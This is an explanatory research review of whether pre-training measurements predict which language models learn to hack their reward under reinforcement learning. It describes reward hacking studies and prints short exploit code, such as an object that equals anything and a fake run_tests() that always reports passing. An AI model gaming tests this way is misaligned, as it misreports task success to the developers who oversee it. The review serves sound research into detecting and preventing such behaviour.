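# Testing whether measurements taken before reinforcement learning predict which models learn to hack their reward

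## Why a hidden tendency can only be checked by later training

Reward hacking is behaviour in which an AI model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward, while failing the task its developers intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and a training algorithm makes the better-scoring kinds of answer more common. A grader with a loophole scores an exploit as highly as a proper solution, so the algorithm strengthens both. Developers would like to know before an expensive training run whether a model is likely to end up exploiting its grader, and several research groups have looked for early signs in models' answers and internal computations. If a model has not yet hacked anything, there is no hack to compare such a sign with, so researchers can only check the sign by training the model and seeing what it learns.

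### Training with an automatic grader

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights. Developers first set the weights in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. Many then add mid-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture. Along the way they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and some developers publish them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took published checkpoints from across the pretraining and mid-training of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained each one further. The checkpoint where a reinforcement learning run begins is called its starting checkpoint.

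For programming tasks the grader is usually a program that runs tests on the submitted code. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, is the algorithm behind several recent studies of reward hacking. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers (an answer sampled during reinforcement learning is a rollout), scores all of them, and turns each reward $r_i$ into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

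$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO makes every token in a rollout more probable if the rollout's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. The advantage depends only on how a rollout's reward compares with the others in its group. *RePO* (2025), a paper on a later variant of the method, points out that when every rollout in the group earns the same reward, the advantage is zero and the learning signal from that prompt shrinks. GRPO therefore doesn't reinforce an exploit until some rollout contains it and scores better than others in the same group.

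A small example shows what an exploit looks like. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with a deliberately leaky set of tests. Where the task was to sort a list, the model came to submit code along these lines:

```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def sort_list(xs):
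    return AlwaysEqual()
```

The test compares the returned object with the correctly sorted list. The object counts as equal to anything, so the test passes, and nothing gets sorted. The leaky tests supply an exploitable reward. A complete test suite, which the experimenters keep out of training, supplies the true reward and exposes the hack. (How wide the gap between the two must be, and how many rollouts must hack before one speaks of a model that has learned to, are choices that differ between studies.)

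How strongly GRPO reinforces a rare hack depends on the other rollouts in its group. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) gave 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing either the real tests or a check with a loophole. In a group of sixteen rollouts where fifteen compile but fail and one hacks, the hack gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. If eight of the other fifteen had solved the problem honestly, the hack would get only about 0.9, the same as each honest solution. A single exploit on a problem the model cannot solve therefore moves the weights much more than the same exploit on an easier problem. Deng and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why hacking took over sooner when easy prompts came first, since that order concentrates the hard prompts late in training, where correct answers are too scarce to compete with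 hacks.

### Detecting a hack and predicting one

Many of the proposed early signs come from probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives the linear form as $\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$, where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, $W$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted property. High accuracy means that a simple rule can recover the property from the activations, but the survey stresses that the model may not use that information when it generates text. Researchers often take low accuracy to mean that the property is missing from the activations, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), but the probe may have been too weak to extract it. A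 probe also learns from labelled examples, so a good score may show only that it has learned the task, a concern that Mao and colleagues trace to Hewitt and Liang in 2019.

Labels can largely settle whether a detector works when the hacks already exist. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) had six language models judge 5,021 answers from public datasets, each labelled as hack or clean. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.962, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean answer. The labels also showed that four of the judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tool-using sessions than on the rest. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used classifiers on internal states to score 173,561 labelled coding sessions from one model, Qwen3-8B. With simple features of the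 finished files added, the mean AUC within each problem was 0.997. An audit of 305 sessions agreed with the labels 97% of the time.

Classifiers that Jiang and colleagues fitted to successful exploits ranked attempted exploits poorly (0.133 to 0.650 on problems with editable tests, where 0.5 is chance), so even with labelled data, the researchers had to decide what the label should mean. Once they had decided, they could count the classifiers' errors.

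Their classifiers can also score an answer before the model has finished writing it. This still counts as detection here, rather than prediction, because they estimate the label of the current answer, which anyone can check by running the hidden tests once it is finished.

A model's latent propensity is its disposition to learn or express hacking under later training. At the starting checkpoint, before any reinforcement learning, a model can have this disposition even if an ordinary number of sampled answers contains no hacks. A reading is any measurement of latent propensity, whether it comes from activations, answers to direct questions or probabilities. When researchers take a reading, they do not yet have a label to check it against.

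Beigi and colleagues make substitute labels by showing a model fixed pairs of task and answer, questioning it about each pair, and having two judge models grade the replies from 0 to 5 for traits such as reasoning about exploits. Then they look for directions in the activations that separate high grades from low ones. Finding such directions shows that the activations track what the checkpoint is about to write about an exploit. To learn what the same model would do after another hundred steps of training, they still had to follow the training runs onward. Their readings also come from checkpoints within reinforcement learning, so they test a somewhat different forecast from one based on measurements taken beforehand.

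Another option is to estimate the tiny probability of a hack directly. The research group EleutherAI tried this on checkpoints of one open model, GPT-OSS-20b, which it was teaching to exploit graders by supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples). The researchers gave the model opening words of reasoning that tended to lead to an exploit, counted the exploits that followed, and scaled the count down by how unlikely the model was to produce those words unaided. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, but plain sampling put the true rate near 3 in 10,000, about 100,000 times higher. For four kinds of exploit, plain sampling found no hacks at the first three checkpoints, so the researchers had no measured rate that could reveal a similar error.

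The remaining option is to train the model under an exploitable reward and use the outcome as the label. Jiang and colleagues could label an answer with a judge model and a few hidden tests, but labelling a hidden tendency requires a full training run. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours for 325 runs on small models, or about 28 per run. Each run yields only one label, so a study with a hundred thousand labelled rollouts from two runs has only two outcomes for this purpose.

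### Three claims inside one forecast

"This checkpoint will hack, because its reading is high" combines three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the reading is reliable, meaning that a fresh set of prompts, a reworded question or a refitted probe would give much the same value. The second is that the value reflects a disposition to hack rather than, say, coding skill or familiarity with test harnesses. The third is that the disposition leads to hacking under a particular recipe, where the recipe is everything the experimenter settles before the run (the starting checkpoint, the prompts and their order, and the training settings).

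Reliability is easy to test because repeating a measurement requires no reinforcement learning. It is harder to test whether the value reflects a disposition. Comparing models of equal skill helps, and so does altering the activations and checking whether behaviour changes. Only training runs can test whether the disposition leads to hacking.

Suppose that a checkpoint with a high reading trains for 200 steps and never hacks. The reading may have been noise, or a steady measurement of the wrong thing, such as the model's familiarity with Python's test tools. Or the disposition may have been real, but the run did not bring it out. Perhaps no rollout happened to include the exploit, or honest solutions were so common that the exploit earned no advantage over them, or the run stopped too early. Chance could also explain the result, since a second run of the same recipe with a different seed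 (the random starting number) might have produced hacking. The failed forecast therefore counts against the three claims jointly, without showing which one is wrong. To narrow down the cause, an experimenter would have to repeat the reading, repeat the run with new seeds, and try the same checkpoint under another recipe.

Even a correct forecast does not by itself show that the measurement detected a tendency to hack. If models that are better at coding both score higher on the measurement and find exploits sooner, the measurement will predict hacking while reflecting only skill. That may not matter to a developer who only wants a warning, although an ordinary coding test would then have given the same warning with less effort.

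### A disposition under one recipe

Whether a model's latent propensity to hack shows up depends on its later training, much as sugar dissolves in water but not in oil. Deng and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence for this. They held the starting model fixed and changed only the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts or the learning rate, and the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half the rollouts hack, shifted markedly. Four prompt orderings that they picked with the help of a simulator delayed hacking for 96.6% longer, on average, than four more ordinary orderings. Onset also varied between repeated runs of a single recipe. They therefore define the prediction target as a probability distribution, $p(t_{50} \mid R)$, over possible onset times $t_{50}$ under recipe $R$. They also found that a higher hack rate before training did not necessarily lead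 to an earlier onset.

Mao and colleagues reach a similar position for ordinary task ability. Their term is reachability, which they define as

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}_U\left[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\right]$$

or, in words, the best average performance $J$ that any allowed training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ can bring out of checkpoint $\theta_0$ within budget $B$, averaging over the randomness $U$ of training. They write that the constraints on training "are part of the measurement". Their most striking case is a pair of OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Present performance had given no hint of the gap. This is arithmetic, of course, and nobody should assume that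 hacking behaves alike, but it does show that two checkpoints can match on a behavioural score and differ greatly in what training makes of them.

Replacing $J$ with a hack rate turns the formula into a candidate definition of latent propensity. The supremum is then the hack rate under the recipe that would bring out the most hacking. A developer deciding whether to start a run cares about the hack rate under the recipe they plan to use, and the two quantities could rank checkpoints differently. A measurement of the starting checkpoint alone also cannot account for differences caused by prompt order or learning rate. The fair test is whether it ranks checkpoints correctly when the rest of the recipe stays the same.

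### What a clean sample leaves open

Drawing more samples makes a rare hack more likely to appear, but can still miss it. If every sampled answer hacks with the same small probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hack in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per prompt before training in one of their two environments. Their default was 256 rollouts per training step, so a run of 200 steps produces 51,200 rollouts.

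| Hack probability per answer | Chance of at least one hack in 1,024 samples | Expected hacks in 51,200 rollouts | Chance of at least one in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 51 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.0005 | 0.05% |

At a hack rate of 1 in 10,000, a check with 1,024 samples will most likely find no hacks, but the training run will almost certainly contain several for GRPO to reinforce. Finding zero hacks in 1,024 samples only bounds the rate $p$ below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and a rate of 0.3% would produce around 150 hacks in the run on average. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a check needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of catching at least one hack.

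$p$ does not stay constant once training starts. The first reinforced hack will tend to raise it, and reinforcing honest solutions may lower it, so the last two columns are only a rough guide to whether a first hack will occur during the run. Some real prompts are also easier to exploit than others. Deng and colleagues sampled about a million answers across 992 prompts, which would be enough to estimate an average rate of 1 in 10,000 reliably, but this took as many rollouts as twenty training runs of 200 steps.

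A sample with no hacks in it can mean two things. The starting checkpoint may hack rarely, but often enough that a larger sample would reveal it. A reading from activations might save money in this case, but more sampling would also work. Alternatively, the hack may be absent from any sample of practical size, yet the model learns it quickly. If the hack's probability is 1 in 100 million, a training run would almost never produce it by chance. If such models still hack reliably, training must have raised the probability before the first hack occurred, perhaps by rewarding a similar behaviour. Models can also differ in how fast they learn, since a reinforced exploit may spread across all prompts in one model and stay confined to a single prompt in another. In these cases, a reading from activations could provide information that sampling before training cannot.

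The four kinds of exploit that never appeared in EleutherAI's early samples resemble this latter situation. The training examples did not include them, and the model produced none at the first three checkpoints measured, but by the last one it used them in 44% of attempts. The early rate may have been low rather than negligible, since the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem and could have missed rare exploits. The model also learned from examples of exploits, not from a reward, so the researchers say the method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning.

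In their transcripts, 62.5% of the 56 exploits found at the third checkpoint came from reasoning with no exploit-related word, such as "cheat" or "bypass". By the fifth checkpoint, that share had fallen to 16.7% of 192 exploits. The hacks looked accidental at first and deliberate later. A measurement that responds only to deliberate plans could therefore stay low while the model produces its first hacks, which are the ones that reinforcement learning would have to find and amplify.

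## What counts as having learned to hack

A researcher needs two rules to give a training run a single label, such as "this checkpoint learned to hack" or "hacking took over at step 90": one for judging each answer and one for judging the whole run. Researchers who train similar models in nearly the same environment have chosen different rules, and the same checkpoint can count as having learned to hack under one set of rules but not under another.

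### Labelling a single answer

Several studies share a coding environment built on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard problems. Each problem ends with a remark that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but the model never sees that function. If its answer defines a function of the same name, Python runs the model's version instead of the real one. The following answer to a problem about medians therefore gets full marks:

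```python
class Solution:
    def findMedianSortedArrays(self, nums1, nums2):
        return 0

def run_tests():
    print("All tests passed")
```

An answer that replaces the tests earns the same reward as a correct solution. The researchers also run the real tests on every answer, without counting the results toward the reward, and sort the answers by whether the code works and whether the model replaced the tests. Deng and colleagues use the same loophole but define the categories differently.

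| The answer contains | Label in Wong and colleagues | Label in Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution that passes the model's own tests | Reward hacking | Hack (successful) |
| Wrong solution that fails the model's own tests | Attempted reward hacking | Hack (attempted), if the tests are harmful |
| Correct solution plus the model's own tests | Correct; attempted reward hacking | Hack (superfluous), if the tests are harmful |
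| Correct solution, no tests | Correct | Correct |
| Wrong solution, no tests | Incorrect | Other |

Deng and colleagues call a replacement `run_tests()` harmful if it accepts a placeholder that only returns 0, rejects a known correct solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests. The last condition is broad because the real suites typically contain dozens of checks, so a model that solves the problem and adds three sensible tests of its own may well count as a hacker. Deng and colleagues argue that harmful tests show an intent to hack even if the solution works. This seems too strong for a model that read the name of a missing function and wrote the function.

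Superfluous hacks, which are correct solutions that also replace the tests, are worth tracking because GRPO reinforces the whole answer and so makes replacing tests more common. In some runs of an earlier version of the environment, these answers later gave way to plain hacks. After training in that version, about 79% of answers to test problems were plain hacks and another 14% were superfluous hacks, so the final hack rate ranges from 79% to 93% depending on the label.

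Deng and colleagues also built a variant called LAZY, where the grader accepts any code that passes the examples printed in the problem. One rollout for a grid-colouring problem returned the expected numbers for three particular inputs and 0 for almost everything else. An answer counts as a hack only if it passes every printed example and fails every other test. A flawed but genuine algorithm usually passes a few of the other tests, so it is labelled "other", as is a hard-coded answer that passes one extra test by luck. Because the LAZY label tends to miss real hacks and the overwriting label tends to include harmless answers, a 50% hack rate means something different under each.

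### Labelling a whole run

In the earlier version of the environment, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training. At 256 rollouts per step, that is about one such answer every four steps, so GRPO has examples to reinforce almost from the start.

Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers. They also count runs that degenerate, with correct answers falling below half their original rate. A model that produces only wrong answers has not necessarily learned the exploit, so a study of latent propensity should record degeneration separately.

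They repeated every experiment with ten seeds. With no monitor in place, all ten runs on the standard, hard problems learned to hack. On an easier set of the same size, only six of ten did, even though every run started from the same checkpoint and used the same problems. The seed also shuffles the order of the problems, so some of the variation may come from the order. Someone who trained only once on the easier problems would have had roughly a 60% chance of calling the checkpoint a hacker. Even with ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 26% to 88%. A checkpoint's label is therefore better expressed as the share of runs that hack under a given recipe than as a yes or no, and choosing the number of seeds is part of designing the experiment.

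Researchers also have to choose which feature of the hack-rate curve to use. The loosest rule counts a run if any rollout hacks. With a base hack rate of 0.09%, a run of 200 steps would contain about 46 hacks or attempts even if the model learned nothing, so nearly every run would count. The final hack rate describes the model that the developer ends up with. Deng and colleagues use onset at a 50% hack rate. Another option is to require a hack rate of 25% at two consecutive evaluations. Two invented runs show how much the choice matters:

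| Training step | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 | 150 | 175 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0% | 10% | 55% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Run B | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 45% |

Run A starts hacking earlier than run B, but B finishes with three times A's hack rate. If a run counts as having learned to hack once its hack rate crosses 50%, only A counts, from step 75. If the rate must instead reach 25% at two consecutive evaluations, only B counts, from step 150. A measurement taken before training that scored A's starting checkpoint higher than B's would look right under the 50% rule and wrong under the 25% rule.

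Requiring two evaluations excludes brief spikes, some of which are noise. The standard recipe uses only 16 prompts per step, with 16 rollouts each. In the extreme case, the rollouts for a prompt either all hack or all don't. If 35% of prompts currently produce hacks, a single step then has about a 16% chance of reaching the 50% threshold, and ten such steps have about an 82% chance of reaching it at least once. Measuring the hack rate on a larger, fixed set of prompts would remove most of this noise.

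### Hacking that retreats and returns

The hacking rate in a real run can also fall and then recover. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, in an adapted version of the `run_tests()` environment. Over roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts replaced the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the models wrote real checks that their own code could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they resumed replacing the tests, this time with print statements that cannot fail, and successful hacks became dominant. Both models showed this pattern across five seeds. After training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

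If the researchers had stopped at step 20, they might have concluded that the models had tried hacking and dropped it. The onset also depends on whether the label counts attempts, which are common from the first step, or successful hacks, which only become dominant after step 25. It isn't clear that the early attempts were meant to cheat, because a model that tries to write correct tests but gets the expected values wrong would produce the same thing. Deng and colleagues' definition would still class such tests as harmful, because they reject a correct solution.

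Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. When they switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, still went back. They also capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, and lowering the cap from 50 to 10 made hacking return sooner in both models. An experimenter who had used only the easier problems would have classified Phi-4-mini as a model that doesn't hack, even though it hacks almost every time after training on the harder ones.

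### Runs that end before onset

If a run stops at step 200 without crossing the threshold, its onset would come after step 200, if at all. Statisticians call such a run censored. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset of such a run, which is simple but can reverse the result of a comparison.

Suppose five runs from checkpoint X cross the threshold at steps 182, 186, 190, 194 and 198. Two of the five runs from checkpoint Y cross at steps 150 and 170, and the other three reach step 200 without crossing. If the researcher records 200 as the onset for those three, Y has an earlier average onset than X (184 against 190), although most of its runs never hacked.

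Deng and colleagues compare medians, which would rank these two checkpoints correctly. But if more than half the runs are censored, the median is just the length of the run. This may have happened with one of their eight test recipes, which used a lower learning rate than the others. For that recipe, their simulator's forecast of the median onset and an estimate based on five real runs both have an error of exactly zero, probably because most runs never crossed the threshold and every method returned the last step. If so, the zero error isn't evidence that the simulator can predict when hacking starts.

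The usual remedy is to record the last observed step along with whether the run had crossed the threshold by then. The Kaplan–Meier estimator turns these records into the estimated share of runs that have not yet crossed by step $t$:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of runs that cross at step $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that, just before $t_i$, are still under observation and have not yet crossed. At step 200, the formula gives $\frac{4}{5} \times \frac{3}{4} = 60\%$ for checkpoint Y and zero for X. Counting by hand would give the same values, but the formula also handles runs of different lengths. It assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to hacking. If researchers cut a run short because its answers looked suspicious, the estimate will be too optimistic.

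Longer training can show whether a model that has not hacked would learn to do so later. Wong and colleagues extended their runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes in hack rates on the test problems. Most of the runs that showed no hacking at step 400 were therefore probably not about to start.

### When the expected hacking never appears

Some researchers have tried to produce hacking and failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning, mainly on the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3, using about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and sometimes gave the model a second attempt with feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts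 at a solution that had bugs but passed weak tests. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, got every run of a smaller Qwen3 model to hack on hard problems. One possible reason is that their single loophole works on every prompt, so a hack reinforced on one problem is useful on all the others, whereas EleutherAI spread the training over many exploits.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports seven failed attempts with Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with a single seed. The model played the word-guessing game Wordle for a flawed reward based on coloured tiles. In principle, a player could exploit this reward by collecting tiles instead of solving the puzzle. In the early attempts, the exploit earned only about 0.03 to 0.04 more reward than ordinary play. For the sixth, the experimenter raised this advantage to about 1.2. Partway through training, games lengthened to the maximum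 of six turns and the reward rose, as expected of a model collecting tiles. By the end, games had shortened to 3.75 turns and the hacking had disappeared. A seventh run, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, also ended without hacking.

A model may fail to learn to hack because it has a low propensity for hacking, because it explores too little, or because the setup gives it no reason to hack, as in the early Wordle runs. Experimenters can check the setup by comparing the reward for a scripted exploit with the reward for honest play. They can also ask the model to hack and see whether training then reinforces the hacking. EleutherAI's prompted runs effectively did this, and suggest that its models could find the exploits and earn reward from them.

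A different check is whether the model can find the exploit by exploring. Before the sixth Wordle run, the experimenter ran 200 games with the starting model and found that longer games already earned more of the flawed reward (a correlation of 0.47), so GRPO had examples to learn from. A model can also be too weak to reach the exploit. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox (2026)*, which studies agents in a small simulated environment, raises this possibility for its own null results, since an agent that fails at everything can't hack. Those runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

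A run in which the model doesn't learn to hack is good evidence of a low propensity to hack only if its rollouts contained hacks that scored better than the alternatives and those hacks still failed to spread, preferably across several seeds. The sixth Wordle run comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it is one run of a very small model.

A model can also be labeled a hacker by mistake. After the seven failures, the Wordle experimenter built hacking models by fine-tuning on examples from a scripted player, and labeled one candidate a hacker because its true score had dropped by 0.051. The experimenter then repeated the recipe twice and measured the results on a matched set of puzzles. The true score changed by −0.002 and +0.002, so the experimenter withdrew the label.

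### Learning an exploit and pursuing reward

So far, the labels describe what a model does with the exploit the experimenters left open. A model that writes its own `run_tests()` in every answer may have picked up a single habit that GRPO reinforced. Or it may have learned to pursue reward itself, and would then look for anything that raises its score, including loopholes it never encountered in training. Both could produce the same hack-rate curve, so researchers need to test the model on something new.

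Wong and colleagues partly test whether hacking generalizes by renaming the test function during evaluation, choosing from eleven alternatives such as `check_solution`. A model that still hacks has learned more than one function name, but it may have learned only one exploit. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-32B on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 new kinds. When asked to look for exploits, each model found about 35% of those in the test set. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited less than 5%. Even using unfamiliar loopholes doesn't prove that a model is pursuing reward.

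Wu and Tang measured their two models' activations during reinforcement learning along directions for "shortcut", "deception" and "evaluation awareness", each derived from pairs of contrasting sentences. The shortcut direction tracked hacking most closely. They take this to suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than as a strategy aimed at the evaluator. But one of the sentences used to define "shortcut" describes closing support tickets without fixing anything in order to "maximize my score". A model that pursued reward for its own sake might also score high on that direction, so the result doesn't show whether the models learned to take shortcuts or to pursue reward.

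The difference matters most outside the training environment. Deng and colleagues cite *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) for the concern that reward hacking in training may generalise to harmful actions after deployment. A measurement that correctly predicts when `run_tests()` hacks will take over has not yet been shown to predict such actions. To test whether it can, researchers would need to label each trained model by its behaviour on loopholes and tasks kept out of training.

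## Hack rates sampled before training, and when hacking later takes over

The simplest way to forecast reward hacking is to sample answers from the starting checkpoint and count the hacks, which requires no access to activations. Hacking would be expected to take over sooner in a model with a higher base hack rate. Because this rate is easy to measure, a measurement of model internals is useful only if it predicts hacking better. The base hack rate is fairly good at predicting which of several exploits one model will learn, but much less reliable for comparing models or training recipes.

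### A planted word

The simplest test of frequency as a predictor comes from *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a write-up by Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted model training. Its researchers asked Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with one billion parameters, for a story about an ancient forest, and secretly added reward whenever the story contained a chosen word. They knew how often the model used each word before training. They did a separate training run for each word, with 100 steps at a batch size of 128, and noted when half the stories contained that word.

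| Hidden word | Stories containing it before training | Expected number in a batch of 128 | Step at which half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | Not by step 100 (47.7% by then) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

More common words took over sooner, without exception. Prime Intellect describes the relation as log-linear above a frequency of about 1%, with each doubling in frequency bringing takeover three to five steps earlier, and as flatter below that. The data support this only loosely. Just three words are above 1%, and one of them, "whisper", had passed the halfway mark before training began. That leaves two measured times, and a line fits any two points. Below 1%, the curve is flat only between "copper" and "ocean". Takeover comes about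 15 steps earlier per doubling from "ocean" to "midnight", and more than 55 steps earlier over the single doubling from "Tuesday" to "copper".

The low frequencies are also uncertain. All six frequencies are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One hit in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and three hits with 0.1% to 1.4%. These counts are too small to show which of the three words was the rarest.

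Still, the rare words took longer than constant growth would predict. If training multiplied a word's odds by the same factor at every step, each doubling of the starting frequency would save the same number of steps. On that assumption, extending the line through "midnight" and "forgotten" gives about step 25 for "copper" and step 28 for "Tuesday". Prime Intellect attributes the extra time to an early "search" phase. When a word appears in one batch out of five, most updates cannot reinforce it.

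Part of the delay for "Tuesday" may also come from how awkwardly the word fits into a forest story, which its frequency doesn't measure. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points ("iron" rose by 20 points), apparently because the model had to learn a different kind of story in which a weekday made sense. "Copper" fits into a forest story as a copper key, and rewarding it caused almost no such changes.

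The experiment measures how fast training amplifies an arbitrary feature. The model has no way to know that the hidden word earns a bonus, so using it isn't a deliberate exploit, and a story with "copper" in it can still be good. The same amplification is part of what happens when a model learns to replace `run_tests()`, but a model that can work out that loophole from the prompt might not need to find it by chance first.

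### Competition from the task

The reward in these runs was a weighted sum,

$$r = (1-w)\, r_{\text{visible}} + w\, r_{\text{hidden}},$$

where $r_{\text{visible}}$ scores the task the prompt describes, $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the bonus. Prime Intellect explains its results by "competing gradients" (a gradient is the direction in which an update moves the weights). If rollouts differ a lot in how well they do the task, those differences mostly determine which rollouts training reinforces. If they all do equally well or equally badly, only the hidden word separates them.

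For example, suppose one of the eight rollouts in a GRPO group contains the word, and $w$ is 0.1. If all eight earn the same visible score, the rollout with the word gets an advantage of about 2.6. Making $w$ smaller doesn't reduce this advantage, because GRPO's formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $w$ cancels out. If the visible scores instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the word contributes only about 0.5 to the advantage when $w$ is 0.1.

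To test the idea, the researchers used the same prompt and the same hidden word, "silver", but changed how they scored the visible task. The prompt asked for a short text on the benefits of exercise that met nine conditions, such as using no commas and having exactly five sentences.

| How the visible task was scored | Visible score during training | Step at which half the answers contain "silver" |
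|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all nine checks | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Hacking took over fastest when the task was impossible and slowest when the model could steadily improve at it. In a related test, the researchers banned the letter "v", which made the visible task much harder. Hacking increased, even though the ban would be expected to discourage the word "silver".

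The gaps of a few steps in this table probably mean little, because what seems to be the standard setup crossed 50% at step 58 here and took off at step 64 in another of the company's experiments. The spread from step 38 to step 77 is less likely to be noise, though the post gives only one figure per setting. The base hack rate can't explain that spread, because all five settings began with the same model, prompt and hidden word, and therefore the same base rate.

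Telling the 1B model not to write about metals also made "silver" take off earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64. The shift was smaller in a 3B model, from step 66 to step 53. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals makes related words more likely despite the "not". If so, the instruction raised the base rate, and sampling with the full training prompt before training would have revealed the increase.

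The post also reports that the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaks within two steps of take-off. This is mostly arithmetic, so the peak is not much of a warning sign. A yes-or-no feature with frequency $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%, and the post defines take-off as crossing 50%.

### Counting rewarded hacks

A planted bonus always pays. Real graders accept some exploits and reject others, so a hack can be common and still go nowhere. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two quantities. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with a second language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes mark a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each of 14 kinds of junk answer, the researchers measured how often the starting checkpoint produced it ($\hat p$) and how often the judge accepted it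 (its false-positive rate, FPR). With 256 rollouts per step, the expected number of rewarded hacks is

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

Without fine-tuning, the model gave these answers only 19 times in 174,760, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data containing them in known proportions. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in 36 main runs with seven judges. They counted an exploit as having taken hold when its rate among test answers rose by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations, a much lower threshold than the 50% that Deng and colleagues use.

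In all 12 runs where an exploit took hold, it was the one with the highest exposure. It was the most frequent junk answer before training in only 2 of those runs, and the answer the judge accepted most often in 6. In six further runs, the researchers planted two exploits, one more frequent and the other more acceptable to the judge, and wrote down their prediction before training. The exploit with the higher exposure took hold in all six, as predicted.

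Exposure also predicted when hacking took hold. In a fit to the main runs, the onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so an exploit that started with two rewarded hacks per step took hold around step 138, and one that started with four took hold around step 68. In the six later runs, onset came earlier than the fit predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but still within the prediction's 90% range.

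Exposure no longer predicts which exploit the model will use after the first one has spread. In three of four runs with one design, the other planted exploit had replaced the first by step 300, despite its modest exposure at the start. Once most rollouts contain an accepted hack, the outcome depends on whether another hack is accepted even more often. A measurement that correctly predicts the first exploit might therefore fail to predict the one the finished model will use.

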